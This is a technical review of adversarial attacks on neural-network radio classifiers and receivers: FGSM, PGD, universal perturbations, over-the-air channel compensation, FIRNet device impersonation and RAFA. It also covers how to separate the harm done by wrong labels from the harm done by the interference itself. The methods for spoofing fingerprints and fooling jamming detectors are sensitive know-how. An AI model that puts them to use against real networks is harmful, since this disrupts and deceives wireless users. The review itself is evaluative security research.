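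The jamming classifier in *Jamming Identification with Differential Transformer for Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the interference classifiers in mobile networks. It assigns simulated interference to one of eight types, such as a continuous tone or a sweep across frequencies, from a colour spectrogram of 40 by 40 pixels. The researchers compared several networks under white-box FGSM. When each pixel value could change by up to 3/255 of its range, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 80% at the highest jamming power. Their own transformer (which relates all parts of the image to one another) kept about 95%. At 14/255, or 5.5% of the range, the transformer's accuracy fell to about 40%.

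The LoRa experiments also show that perturbations don't always transfer best between similar networks. Ma and colleagues computed universal perturbations on six networks and tried each on all the others. Perturbations passed between LSTMs and GRUs with success rates of 87% to 90%. But a perturbation computed on one convolutional network fooled a version with two fewer layers only 57.4% of the time, and an LSTM 81.2% of the time. How easily the target is fooled seems to matter as much as how closely it resembles the surrogate. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) reports good transfer between transformer modulation classifiers that differ in depth and in how they divide the signal.

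### Random noise of equal power

Any disturbance makes a classifier fail if it is strong enough. To show that the pattern computed from the gradient matters, researchers add random noise of the same power to the same signals and measure accuracy again. The difference between the two accuracies measures how much the gradient contributed. If the noise does as much damage as the attack, the attack is no more effective than ordinary jamming.

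The protocol experiment shows how much more damage a perturbation can do than noise of equal power. *Intelligent Jamming of Deep Neural Network Based Signal Classification for Shared Spectrum*, an earlier paper by Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, calculates that an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.2 is 12.1 dB weaker than the signal. Adding noise of that power to a signal with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB lowers the ratio to about 10 dB. The loss of quality is noticeable, but it should not push a classifier's accuracy below random guessing, as FGSM did. In their later study, even the attacker with the wrong type of network did more damage than noise of equal power.

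Noise of equal power also had hardly any effect on the fingerprint classifiers between −58 and −30 dB. In Sagduyu and Erpek's experiments, it caused no major drop in accuracy, even at powers where FGSM nearly always succeeded. Sadeghi and Larsson found their universal perturbation far more damaging than Gaussian noise with the same power and the same mean as the data. For the jamming classifier, the reported comparisons are between networks and between perturbation sizes, so it is unclear how much of the fall to 40% would also have occurred with random pixel changes.

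The random-noise control rules out lost signal quality as the main cause of the wrong labels, but it does not show that an attacker needs gradients. A classifier might also mislabel an LTE signal if someone added a weak but ordinary 5G signal to it, which requires no knowledge of the model. Random noise is the weakest baseline, so a stricter test would also include simple structured signals.

### Reading the accuracy figure

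An accuracy figure means little without the number of labels and their frequencies. The table's guessing column assumes that all labels are equally common.

| Experiment | Labels | Accuracy from guessing | Without attack | Under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, recurrent network (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler) | 3 | 33% | about 91% | 8.3% | FGSM, ε = 0.3 |
| Ten LoRa devices (Ma and colleagues) | 10 | 10% | 97.6% | 5.2% | PGD, −30 dB on the spectrogram |
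| Two LoRa devices (Sagduyu and Erpek) | 2 | 50% | 90.6% | 1.3% | FGSM, −3 dB |
| Jamming types, strong jammer (Wang and colleagues) | 8 | 12.5% | nearly 100% | about 40% | FGSM, 14/255 |

Accuracy well below the guessing level shows that the attack steers the classifier towards wrong answers, since a classifier that had merely lost the signal would still be right as often as chance. Some apparent successes are modest by this standard. When Sagduyu and Erpek attacked the two-device classifier with a perturbation computed for a different task (detecting impostors), the classifier erred 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

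Class balance can also limit an attack's measured success rate. The universal attack of Ma and colleagues levelled off at a success rate of 90%, however much power they added. At high power the classifier attributed every packet to the same device, so it was still correct for the tenth of the packets that really came from that device. If that device had sent half of the traffic, the same attack would have scored only 50%, even with the classifier behaving identically.

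Under the attack that reduced accuracy to 8.3%, the network in *Intelligent Jamming* labelled 92% of LTE signals as 5G and all Wi-Fi signals as LTE or 5G. If a device sharing the band only needs to distinguish Wi-Fi from cellular signals, mistaking LTE for 5G makes no difference, but any of the Wi-Fi errors could matter.

The fingerprinting experiment shows that a targeted attack can need much more power than an untargeted one. Untargeted PGD at −30 dB made the classifier misidentify almost every packet, but targeted PGD at the same level made it attribute only 21.3% of packets to the chosen device. By the paper's formula, this share includes the device's own packets, about a tenth of the total. The share rose to 71.6% at −25 dB and to 98.9% at −5 dB. The success rate for arbitrary errors is therefore a poor guide to how well an attacker could impersonate a specific device or hide a jammer.

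An attack can only remove accuracy that the classifier had, so an average over all signal strengths understates its effect on clear signals. Without an attack, the jamming classifiers of Wang and colleagues were right less than 30% of the time when the jammer was 14 dB weaker than everything else the receiver picked up, and nearly 100% of the time when it was 8 dB stronger. The reported fall to 40% occurred with strong jamming, which is also when a missed jammer is most likely to matter. Even so, some errors during an attack would have occurred anyway, because two of the eight types, a BPSK signal and amplitude-modulated noise, look so similar on a spectrogram that the classifier's ability to separate them improved slowly as the jammer grew stronger.

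FGSM and PGD require the attacker to know the exact input. Experiments on stored data give the attacker this input, an assumption that Sadeghi and Larsson called impractical.

In the fingerprinting results, a universal perturbation needed far more power than FGSM against the same convolutional design. FGSM needed −54 dB to mislead 87.2% of packets, while the universal perturbation needed −16 dB to mislead 83.8%, a difference of 38 dB, or a factor of about 6,000 in power. LoRa is also a favourable case for a universal attack, because the classifier's input is the preamble, an opening sequence that all the devices send in the same form, whereas ordinary data traffic is less predictable.

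Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler tested the assumption in another way, by adding a perturbation computed for one window to a different window. This weakened the attack immediately. Shifting the perturbation within the correct window also weakened it. On the modulation data with ε = 0.001, FGSM did no better than random noise once the shift exceeded ten samples.

Ma and colleagues came closest to dropping all the favourable assumptions at once. They computed a universal perturbation using ten devices and a GRU, then used it against a convolutional network trained on ten other devices. They left the start of each packet unaltered to allow for the time an attacker needs to detect the packet. At −18 dB, the attack misled the network on 81.7% of packets, 81.3 percentage points more than noise of equal power. Among these experiments, this is the best evidence that an attacker can cause wrong labels without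 knowing the model or the exact input, although the researchers still added the perturbation on a computer.

### The missing measurements of service

The first premise thus has strong support wherever the attacker can write to the classifier's input. However, the experiments measure only how the classifier labels signals, not how wrong labels affect the network. *Intelligent Jamming* states that misclassification increases packet loss but does not measure that loss. Wang and colleagues call the relationship between identification accuracy and bit error rate (the share of received bits that are wrong) crucial for drone networks, but their simulations measure only accuracy.

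*Replicating the Signature* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier attacks on fingerprinting. All but one of the studies it reviews report success rates without considering the bit error rate, which would show whether the perturbation itself corrupted the data.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, applied seven attacks to a classifier of 24 modulations, with all signals at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. They still judged the outcome by classification accuracy and did not measure bit errors, throughput or delay.

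## Sending a perturbation over the air

An attacker who has only a radio must transmit the perturbation to the receiver because they cannot edit the classifier's input directly. Distance, reflections and clock differences change the perturbation, which then combines with a signal whose received form the attacker does not know.

### The received signal

Kim and colleagues write the received signal as

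r = H_t·x + H_a·δ + n

where x is the wanted signal, δ the perturbation and n noise. H_t is the channel from the legitimate transmitter to the receiver, and H_a the channel from the attacker to the receiver. With each I/Q pair treated as one complex number, a channel multiplies every sample by another complex number, which scales the sample's amplitude and rotates its phase. Adding a perturbation to stored signals amounts to assuming that H_a is 1 for every sample.

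Echoes also spread each sample over later ones. Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, therefore model each signal's path to the receiver as a weighted sum of its recent samples:

z[n] = h₀·x[n] + h₁·x[n−1] + … + h_{K−1}·x[n−K+1] + w[n]

Each h gives the strength and phase of one echo, and w is noise. The receiver gets the sum of two such signals, one from the legitimate transmitter and one from the attacker.

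Phase is especially hard to control. At 5 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, the wavelength is 6 cm, so moving the attacker's antenna 3 cm closer to the receiver reverses the sign of the perturbation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, point out that the phase between the attacker's signal and the client's also drifts, because their oscillators run at slightly different frequencies. If the frequencies differ by one part in a million at 5 GHz, the phase goes through a full cycle every 0.2 milliseconds.

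### How a computed perturbation becomes noise

Suppose the gradient of the loss at four successive samples is 1, 1, −1 and 1 along the I axis and zero along the Q axis. The attacker repeatedly sends this pattern scaled by ε. Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by the sum of the products of the gradient and the received perturbation at each sample.

| What happens on the way | Predicted change in the loss |
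|---|---|
| Nothing | +4ε |
| All samples rotate by 60° | +2ε |
| All samples rotate by 90° | 0 |
| All samples rotate by 180° | −4ε |
| The pattern arrives one, two or three samples late | 0 |
| Each sample rotates by its own random angle | 0 on average, typically ±1.4ε |
| The attacker sends random noise of equal power instead | 0 on average, typically ±1.4ε |

A rotation common to all samples multiplies the perturbation's effect by the cosine of the angle, so the attack helps the classifier as often as it harms it. If each sample is rotated independently, the perturbation loses its pattern and acts as ordinary noise. The attacker loses more from independent rotations as the input gets longer, as in the earlier comparison between aligned perturbations and noise.

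### Compensating for a known channel

Kim and colleagues simulated this problem with the modulation classifier and data that Sadeghi and Larsson had used, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. Their simulated channel included fading (random variation from overlapping echoes), loss over distance and shadowing by obstacles. The attacker knew the model, the received signal and H_a. Low-power perturbations designed without accounting for the channel, as in Sadeghi and Larsson's work, barely reduced the classifier's accuracy.

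An attacker can cancel the channel's effect by dividing each sample of the desired perturbation by the channel, but this uses most of the power where the channel is weakest. Suppose two samples matter equally to the classifier, with channel gains of 1 and 0.1 and a total transmit power of 2. To invert the channel, the attacker must send the second sample at ten times the amplitude of the first. After scaling to the power limit, both arrive with an amplitude of 0.14, for a combined effect of 0.28.

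Kim and colleagues do better by multiplying the desired perturbation by the channel's complex conjugate, which cancels the rotation but puts more power where the channel is strong. In the example, the samples arrive with amplitudes of 1.41 and 0.01, and their combined effect is 1.42, five times as large. The method follows from the fixed-power attack described earlier. The attacker controls only the samples it transmits, so it needs the gradient of the loss with respect to those samples, which by the chain rule contains the conjugate of H_a.

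A compromise minimises the squared distance between the perturbation that arrives and a scaled version of the desired one, d. Apart from its sign, the solution for each sample is

δ = γ·h*·d / (|h|² + λ)

where h* is the conjugate of the channel h, γ is a scaling factor and λ depends on the power limit. With λ = 0 this is channel inversion. As λ grows, it approaches multiplication by the conjugate.

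In the simulations, multiplying the perturbation by the channel's conjugate lowered accuracy more than inverting the channel. The untargeted version did best at most power levels. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its greater freedom in choosing a direction for the perturbation, since a targeted attack on eleven modulations can only choose among ten wrong labels.

The compensation works for only one receiver. A perturbation computed for one of two receivers had no effect on the other, whose channel was different, but one computed from both channels could fool both classifiers at once. An attacker who wants to mislead several base stations with one transmission therefore needs to know the channel to each.

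Extra antennas help an attacker who coordinates them. In *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) found that splitting a fixed power among separate single-antenna attackers did not improve the attack. A single attacker who sent each sample from whichever antenna had the strongest channel at that moment lowered the classifier's accuracy significantly more, and adding antennas increased the effect.

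### Working with less information

The attacker can't easily measure H_a exactly, because only the receiver observes the perturbation as it arrives. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who knows only the channel's statistical distribution. The attacker simulates many channels, computes a perturbation for each, and uses the first principal component of these perturbations. Sadeghi and Larsson did the same with perturbations computed for different inputs.

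This attack still used the exact input, but it did less damage than one that used the exact channel and only 40 earlier inputs. Knowing the channel therefore seems to matter more to a radio attacker than knowing the input. The journal version by Kim and colleagues adds a black-box test, in which an attack built on a surrogate with the target's layers but different weights worked about as well as the attack with limited channel information. When the surrogate had one more hidden layer, the attack did little better at high power than one that ignored the channel.

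The result for statistical knowledge depends on how the simulated channels vary. If all phases are equally likely, perturbations computed for different channels point in opposite directions and largely cancel. The papers model the fading with a Rayleigh distribution, which describes a channel's strength but not its phase, so it is unclear how much phase uncertainty these perturbations withstood.

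All of these simulations also assume that the perturbation arrives exactly synchronized with the signal. In the tests by Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, FGSM lost its advantage over random noise with a ten-sample shift. At 20 million samples per second, a common rate for Wi-Fi, that shift would last only half a microsecond.

A universal perturbation tolerates more delay. In their LoRa simulations, Ma and colleagues compared a perturbation that covered the whole input with one that began after the attacker had detected the packet, synchronised to it and waited up to a further millisecond. With enough extra power, the late perturbation was almost as effective as the full one. Many Wi-Fi packets are shorter than a millisecond, so the same delay could make the attacker miss them entirely.

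### One formulation for many channels

Restuccia and colleagues avoid computing a separate perturbation for every signal and channel. They look for one transmission strategy, φ, that works across a set of S received stretches of signal:

maximise over φ: Σ_s Σ_c ω_c · f_c(z_s), subject to g(z_s) ≤ 0

Here z_s is the s-th stretch as it arrives, f_c is the classifier's probability for label c, and ω_c is a weight. For a targeted attack, the weight is +1 for the desired label and −1 for the correct one. If the classifier also has a label for the attacker's device, that label gets a negative weight too. The constraints g limit the transmitted energy and the bit errors that the perturbation causes. Because z_s includes the channel's effect, an attacker with the model's weights can differentiate through both the channel and the classifier.

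Sending a perturbation over the air covers two attacks. In waveform jamming, the attacker repeatedly transmits a short sequence on top of someone else's signal, without synchronising to it. In waveform synthesis, the attacker sends their own signal, shaped to resemble another device's.

In *Hacking the Waveform*, the preprint of the study, Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020) simulated jamming against a classifier that identified 24 modulations with 60% accuracy. Jamming cut its accuracy to a third without fading, but even a strong jamming signal cut it only to a half after passing through a fading channel. For the ten Wi-Fi devices that a fingerprinting model recognised best, accuracy fell in some cases from 70% to 20%. These tests compared jamming only with no jamming, so the figures do not separate the effect of the computed waveform from that of random jamming with equal power.

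The researchers also tested the synthesis attack on software-defined radios in an office. The target network told five nominally identical radios apart with 59% accuracy, and the researchers used five other radios to imitate them. When the imitating radios sent their own signals, the classifier gave the intended label 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Replaying recordings of the legitimate radios raised this only to 30%, although the recordings contained the right fingerprints. Restuccia and colleagues conclude that the channel weakened the imitation, though the replaying radios would also have added imperfections.

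Their answer is FIRNet, a neural network that learns how to filter the attacker's signal. A finite impulse response (FIR) filter replaces each sample with a weighted sum of recent samples, which is the same operation that echoes perform. Training proceeds in a loop:

1. The attacker generates ordinary Wi-Fi signals and assigns each a device to imitate.
2. FIRNet filters the signals, starting with weights that leave them almost unchanged.
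3. The attacker transmits the result, and the receiver processes and classifies it.
4. The attacker reads the classifier's probabilities and adjusts the weights to make the intended device more likely.

The loop includes the channel and the receiver's processing, so FIRNet needs no explicit model of either. With a loose limit on the filter weights, the classifier gave the intended label 79% of the time. This rose to 97% with a looser limit and 20 weights. A tight limit made every signal look as if it came from the same device.

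The classifier recognised the imitations 97% of the time, more often than it recognised the genuine radios. FIRNet had therefore probably found features that this classifier relied on, rather than reproduced the radios' fingerprints. The attack also needs the classifier's probabilities, which an attacker outside the network would not normally see. Gradient descent also requires knowing how those probabilities change with each filter weight, which the attacker would have to estimate from repeated transmissions. Restuccia and colleagues suggest using the receiver's acknowledgements as a cruder signal of success.

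This makes the testbed result good evidence for impersonation but weaker evidence for concealing interference. An impersonator sends the entire signal, so there is no other signal to align it with. An attacker who wants an interference classifier to label a signal "clean" must alter a mixture of signals from other transmitters, or at least from several sources.

### RAFA: perturbing a live transmission

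Liu and colleagues tested a perturbation sent on top of another device's transmission. They set three requirements for a practical attack. It must work without real-time access to the victim's infrastructure, so the attacker can neither coordinate with the sender nor see what the receiver measures. It must use simple equipment, which they take to mean a single antenna. The perturbation must also be weak, because strong jamming disrupts the spectrum widely and prompts the spectrum's owner to respond.

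The RAFA system attacks models that use measurements of the channel. The base station obtains these measurements by comparing the preamble it receives with the known original, so a perturbation sent during the preamble distorts them. The two targets are neural networks, but not classifiers. FIRE uses the channel from a device to a base station to predict the channel in the opposite direction, which a multi-antenna base station needs to aim its signal. DLoc estimates a device's position from channels measured by four routers with four antennas each.

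In RAFA, Liu and colleagues compute a universal perturbation because the attacker does not know the channel from the device to the base station. They use smooth approximations for the steps in the base station's preprocessing that have no usable gradient, such as picking a maximum. To handle the unknown phase and delay, they apply random values of both to the current perturbation and raise the average loss over all the draws. Delay is easy to simulate in Wi-Fi, which divides its band into narrow subcarriers, because a delay Δt rotates the phase of the subcarrier at frequency f by 2πfΔt. The attacker transmits copies of the perturbation continuously and does not need to know when a packet begins.

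RAFA measures H_a, the channel from the attacker to the base station, rather than averaging over it, because the channel's effect on the perturbation is practically unlimited. Radio waves follow the same paths in both directions, so the attacker can estimate the channel from the base station's regular beacons and use the estimate for the return direction. The attacker also needs to correct for the base station's transmit power, which it gets from public documents.

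In the FIRE experiment, the base station was a commercial Asus router with four antennas in a 10 by 7 metre laboratory. The attacker's radio stayed in one place while the client moved among 16 positions. At each position, the researchers ran five rounds and transmitted RAFA's perturbation, a plain universal perturbation and Gaussian noise for ten seconds each. No subcarrier's perturbation could exceed 20% of the client's average channel amplitude. On average, RAFA's perturbation had less than 5% of the client's power, a perturbation-to-signal ratio below −13 dB.

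| Target and attack | Setting | Budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE, RAFA | Radio | 20% | 4.06 dB lower quality |
| FIRE, plain universal perturbation | Radio | 20% | About 1.8 dB lower |
| FIRE, Gaussian noise | Radio | 20% | About 1.9 dB lower |
| FIRE, RAFA | Simulation | 30% | 7.77 dB lower |
| FIRE, attack that knows the input | Simulation | 30% | 10.97 dB lower |
| DLoc, RAFA | Simulation | 50% | Median error up 0.71 m |
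| DLoc, plain universal perturbation | Simulation | 50% | Median error up 0.02 m |
| DLoc, Gaussian noise | Simulation | 50% | Median error up 0.08 m |

Quality here means the signal-to-noise ratio of FIRE's predicted channel, which was 17.8 dB without an attack. DLoc's median error was originally 1.04 metres.

The plain universal perturbation did no better than noise in the radio test, as the four-sample example suggests. RAFA did about twice as well as either, so its effect came partly from the computed pattern and not just from the power. Without a measurement of the channel H_a, RAFA's effect on FIRE shrank by 59.5%. Ignoring phase and delay reduced it by only 7.5%, probably because FIRE's preprocessing corrects for them. For DLoc, where the perturbation reaches four separate routers, ignoring phase and delay reduced the effect by 73.4%.

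Liu and colleagues calculate that the damage to FIRE's predictions would cut the user's data rate by 26.85%. They derived this figure from the signal-to-noise ratio and did not measure traffic.

Several features of the experiment favoured the attacker. Computing a perturbation took about 30 seconds with the settings used, and the attacker must repeat the computation whenever H_a changes. H_a may rarely change in a laboratory where the attacker and router are fixed. On a busy street, or for an attacker in a moving car, the perturbation would be out of date before the attacker could send it.

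The way the attacker learns H_a also fits Wi-Fi better than the mobile networks for which FIRE was designed. Wi-Fi uses the same frequency in both directions. Those mobile networks use separate frequencies, so measuring the channel in one direction does not directly give the channel in the other, and the base station has to predict it. An attacker there would have to predict H_a too.

Finally, a prediction of a channel or a position gets worse whichever way a perturbation pushes it, so a perturbation can do harm at most phases, even where the linear approximation predicts that the effects of opposite phases cancel. A classifier's label, by contrast, changes only if the input crosses a decision boundary, and an attacker who wants to hide interference needs it to cross a particular boundary. RAFA shows that a weak transmission can exploit a neural network in a working receiver, but no one has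 tested how often the same method would flip an interference label.

### Are digital results an upper bound?

*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) argues that ordinary optimisation cannot compute the worst possible attack over the air. The study covers models that recognise people or their activities from the way bodies disturb Wi-Fi channels. Before such a model receives any data, the receiver adjusts its amplification to the incoming power (automatic gain control) and searches for the start of each packet (synchronisation). Both steps involve thresholds and sudden switches, where a gradient is zero or undefined. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes therefore added perturbations to the measured channels just before the model, and they describe the results as a strict upper bound on what an attacker could achieve.

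They then smoothed each perturbation to make it more like a real radio disturbance, which affects neighbouring frequencies, successive moments and nearby antennas in related ways. On two data sets for activity recognition, this lowered the average success rate of white-box attacks from 53.5% to 27.1% and from 75.4% to 19.3%. The success rate of universal perturbations with a tenth of the signal's power fell from 59.1% to 30.3% and from 72.3% to 20.5%. Attacks on person identification mostly failed with or without smoothing. However, these attacks were targeted and those on activity recognition were not, so the comparison does not show that identification is inherently safer.

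The large reductions support the view that testing attacks on stored data overstates the danger of attacks sent by radio. RAFA's simulations also support this view, since removing the attacker's knowledge of the input reduced the effect on FIRE from 10.97 to 7.77 dB.

However, the claim of a strict upper bound is too strong, because it assumes that the digital search finds the worst perturbation within its budget. Gradient methods do not guarantee this, and one of the paper's results indicates that they missed it. On one identification data set, adding the physical restriction raised average success from 2.2% to 5.4%. Every restricted perturbation also lies within the unrestricted budget, so a perfect unrestricted search would have done at least as well.

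The bound also assumes that a weak transmission changes the model's input only slightly. Synchronisation errors could break this assumption. If interference makes a receiver misjudge where a packet starts, a classifier of raw I/Q samples gets a different stretch of signal, and the difference between two unrelated stretches has twice the signal's power. Ma and colleagues say it is still unclear how adversarial attacks affect synchronisation.

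Even if the worst attack is hard to find, an adequate one can still succeed. RAFA used smooth approximations of the receiver's processing and still worked against a commercial router with its gain control and synchronisation running. FIRNet treats the receiver as a black box. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes cite earlier radio attacks on Wi-Fi sensing, including WiAdv, which imitates gestures. They have not yet checked their smoothed perturbations against data from such attacks, so the reduction they report is only an estimate of how much the radio channel limits an attacker.

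## Harm from added interference and harm from a wrong label

A perturbation that an attacker sends by radio can degrade service in two ways. It is interference, so it can corrupt data even in a network that has no classifier. It can also make a classifier give a wrong label, which does harm only if the network acts on that label. If accuracy and throughput both fall during an attack, the wrong labels may have slowed the traffic, or the interference may have lowered each one separately.

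### Controls that separate the two causes

The cleanest control repeats the attack but holds the label at the value the classifier would have given without it. The perturbation still reaches the receiver but no longer affects the label. Switching the classifier off works equally well only if the network then behaves as it would with the correct label. If the base station falls back to a different setting, that adds another difference between the two runs.

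A full test has four conditions. The throughputs in this example are invented.

| Perturbation on the air | Label the network uses | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| No | Correct | 20 Mbps |
| Yes | Correct | 14 Mbps |
| No | Wrong | 19 Mbps |
| Yes | Wrong | 8 Mbps |

The attack reduces throughput by 12 Mbps. Interference alone causes 6 Mbps of that loss, even with the correct label. The other 6 Mbps are lost only when the label is also wrong. On an undisturbed link, a wrong label reduces throughput by just 1 Mbps, so most of its harm depends on the interference, possibly because the wrong label makes the base station choose an MCS too fast to withstand the perturbation.

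Comparing an attack with random noise of equal power, as in the accuracy experiments, does not isolate the effect of the wrong label. Noise can flip labels too, and a computed pattern may corrupt more or less data than noise does. If an attack lowers throughput more than equal-power noise, the pattern is responsible, but it may have lowered throughput by corrupting the data directly rather than by changing the label. In the Open RAN experiments where the attacker edits stored data and transmits no perturbation, the matching control is the same jammer with a correct label.

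### Hiding a modulation without losing the data

Some transmitters perturb their own signals to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper. The intended receiver already knows the modulation and runs no classifier, so any additional bit errors come directly from the perturbation. Flowers and colleagues argued that such an attack is of little use if it ruins the transmission, so they measured the receiver's bit error rate as well as the eavesdropper's accuracy.

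They first added FGSM perturbations directly to the classifier's input. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −10 dB, accuracy fell below random guessing. Gaussian noise needed about 8 dB more power (roughly six times as much) to have the same effect. They then simulated transmission through a noisy channel to both the eavesdropper and the receiver.

BPSK reception suffered least from the perturbation. At −4 dB, where the perturbation has 40% of the signal's power, the eavesdropper's accuracy fell to about zero, and the receiver's bit error rate did not noticeably change as long as the signal-to-noise ratio was above 15 dB. At a more typical ratio of 10 dB, the transmitter needed about 4 dB more power to keep the error rate unchanged. With a weaker perturbation, at −8 dB, it needed only about 2 dB more, but an eavesdropper with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB still identified the modulation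 20% of the time. For QPSK, reducing the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20% required about 4 dB more power.

The perturbations caused more bit errors in denser modulations. With 8PSK, perturbations of −8 dB or stronger caused errors even without noise. With 16QAM, which has 16 states, a perturbation at −4 dB corrupted about 16% of the bits in a noiseless channel, and one at 0 dB corrupted about 25%. Flowers and colleagues concluded that these strong attacks would often hurt the receiver more than the eavesdropper. At the same bit error rate, noise alone would have reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy more than the attack did.

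The spacing between symbols explains much of this difference. If the average symbol has an amplitude of 1, a BPSK symbol is 1 away from the boundary with its neighbour, and a 16QAM symbol is only 0.32 away. A perturbation at −4 dB has an amplitude of about 0.63, which can push a 16QAM symbol across a boundary but not a BPSK symbol.

These simulations had no error-correcting code. Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, added one in which two-thirds of the transmitted bits were data. They used PGD with a perturbation of about 7% of the signal's energy, and scaled the result to keep the transmitter within its power limit. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the eavesdropper's accuracy, averaged over eight modulations, fell from 87% to 33%. Random noise of the same size made little difference. The receiver decoded BPSK and QPSK without errors even when the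 perturbation was four times as strong, but it made many errors with 64QAM.

Hameed and colleagues then computed perturbations that took the receiver into account. One method subtracts the bit error rate, multiplied by a weight λ, from the classifier's loss, which favours perturbations that do little damage to the data. Another removes the part of each PGD step that would change the bit error rate. Because a count of wrong bits has no usable gradient, they estimated one by changing the signal slightly at random and comparing the resulting error rates.

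At signal-to-noise ratios of 12 dB and above, these perturbations fooled the eavesdropper about as well as the original ones while causing far fewer bit errors. For 64QAM, the version with a large λ caused at most about as many bit errors as random noise of equal power. For 8PSK, the noise could cause far fewer errors than the perturbation. Equal-power noise therefore doesn't reliably reproduce the direct harm of a computed perturbation, which is a reason to prefer the control with a fixed label.

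More redundancy reduced the errors further. When only half of the transmitted bits were data, the receiver decoded perturbed 64QAM without errors at signal-to-noise ratios of 16 dB and above. But each symbol then carried a quarter less data, which reduced throughput. The eavesdropper also improved when it was trained on signals that ranged from clear to very noisy, starting with the clear ones. It then identified more than 60% of signals even when the perturbation was based on the exact signal it received. Stronger perturbations lowered this accuracy but raised the bit error rate again.

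### A Wi-Fi attack designed to spare the link

*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAW, a system that lets a router protect its users from devices that use Wi-Fi sensing to recognise their activities. The router perturbs only the preamble, but this can still cause errors when the device decodes the data that follows, because it decodes that data with a channel estimate taken from the preamble.

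GRAW works without access to the classifier or the classifier's upcoming input. It generates perturbations from the five most recent channel estimates, using a network trained to imitate perturbations computed on a surrogate classifier. As a result, the perturbation's power stays fairly even over time. Methods that process a whole activity at once concentrate power at the moments that most affect the surrogate's output, and these peaks are especially harmful to communication.

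To compare attacks fairly, Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues set each one to the power at which the activity classifier did no better than guessing, then estimated the remaining throughput. For each subcarrier, they divided the signal's power by the combined power of the perturbation and noise, and added the gain from multiple antennas. They looked up the fastest modulation and coding scheme in the Wi-Fi standard that this result would support.

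On a public data set recorded with one transmitting and three receiving antennas, GRAW left the highest throughput. Two baselines that used the gradient itself rather than its sign, one computed for each input and one universal, needed more power than GRAW to fool the classifier and reduced throughput to nearly zero at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB. On the researchers' own data set, with two antennas at each end, GRAW needed more power than these two baselines and left less throughput, so its advantage over them depends on the data. It still did better than two other baselines on that data set.

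The Wi-Fi link never uses the activity label, so the wrong labels caused none of these losses. In the baseline attacks, the same perturbation made the classifier useless and nearly stopped communication.

The researchers also ran GRAW on software-defined radios and measured packet delivery directly. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −4 dB, GRAW cut the classifier's accuracy by more than half, while 99.7% of 1,000-byte packets arrived intact. At −3 dB, 96.3% arrived intact, so one more decibel increased packet losses about twelvefold.

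The bit error rate alone would have been misleading. At −4 dB it was 3 in 10,000, but most of the 8,000-bit packets had no errors, while a few with badly distorted channel estimates had nearly half their bits wrong. If the errors had been spread at random, only about 9% of packets would have arrived without one. The throughput estimates are based on treating the perturbation as steady noise, so they don't reflect this clustering.

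Reducing the classifier to guessing required −2 dB. At that level, delivery was reliable only when the antennas strengthened a single data stream instead of sending several, which gives up some of the potential data rate. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues acknowledge that strong perturbations noticeably degrade the link and recommend using GRAW only when users need it.

### When the label is the message

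In an autoencoder link, two neural networks trained together replace the conventional transmitter and receiver. The encoder turns each of M possible messages into a short sequence of symbols, and the decoder classifies the received sequence as one of the M messages. The label is the decoded message, so a wrong label loses data without any separate decision going wrong.

In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) applied one attack method to three kinds of system. They trained a network to generate many universal perturbations and gave each a random phase to model an attacker that is not synchronised with the transmitter. They measured communication errors for two of the systems, using block error rate for an autoencoder and bit error rate for a neural network that decodes OFDM signals (which divide data among many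 subcarriers). For the third, a modulation classifier, they measured only accuracy, which reflects wrong labels rather than communication errors.

Researchers need to separate the effect of an attack's computed pattern from that of its power, even where every wrong label is a lost message. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, 2026) did this in simulations by comparing its attack with Gaussian jamming of equal power. The attacker knew the decoder's weights and was synchronised with the transmitter. A genetic algorithm evolved perturbations over many generations, keeping those that caused the most decoding errors. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −2 dB, the best perturbation caused a block error rate of about 0.2 in a link that sent four-bit messages, compared with 0.009 for jamming. At −6 dB, with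 three-bit messages, the rates were about 0.001 and 0.00001.

The search overestimated the harm because it favoured perturbations that happened to be tested with noise that made errors more likely. In one test, the chosen perturbations caused an average error rate of 0.68 during the search but 0.24 on new noise. Retesting on new noise, as the researchers did, removes this bias.

For each simulated channel, Ho and colleagues also measured BLER with and without the attack and took the difference, to separate errors due to the attack from those due to the channel. An attacker without access to the target's weights still raised BLER under fading, timing errors, frequency offsets and inaccurate channel estimates, though by less when signals lost more strength along the way. Unlike the comparison with jamming, this difference does not show how many of the additional errors plain noise would also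 have caused.

*Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates four attackers, each aiming at a different receiver, with some of each attacker's power leaking to the other receivers. It counts an attack as successful if the decoder outputs the wrong message and the attacker stays within a power limit. The success rate therefore includes messages that noise, fading or leaked power would have corrupted anyway, and the paper does not subtract them. Jiang and colleagues treat the leakage mainly as something that could reveal the attack, and they adjust the attackers' power to reduce it.

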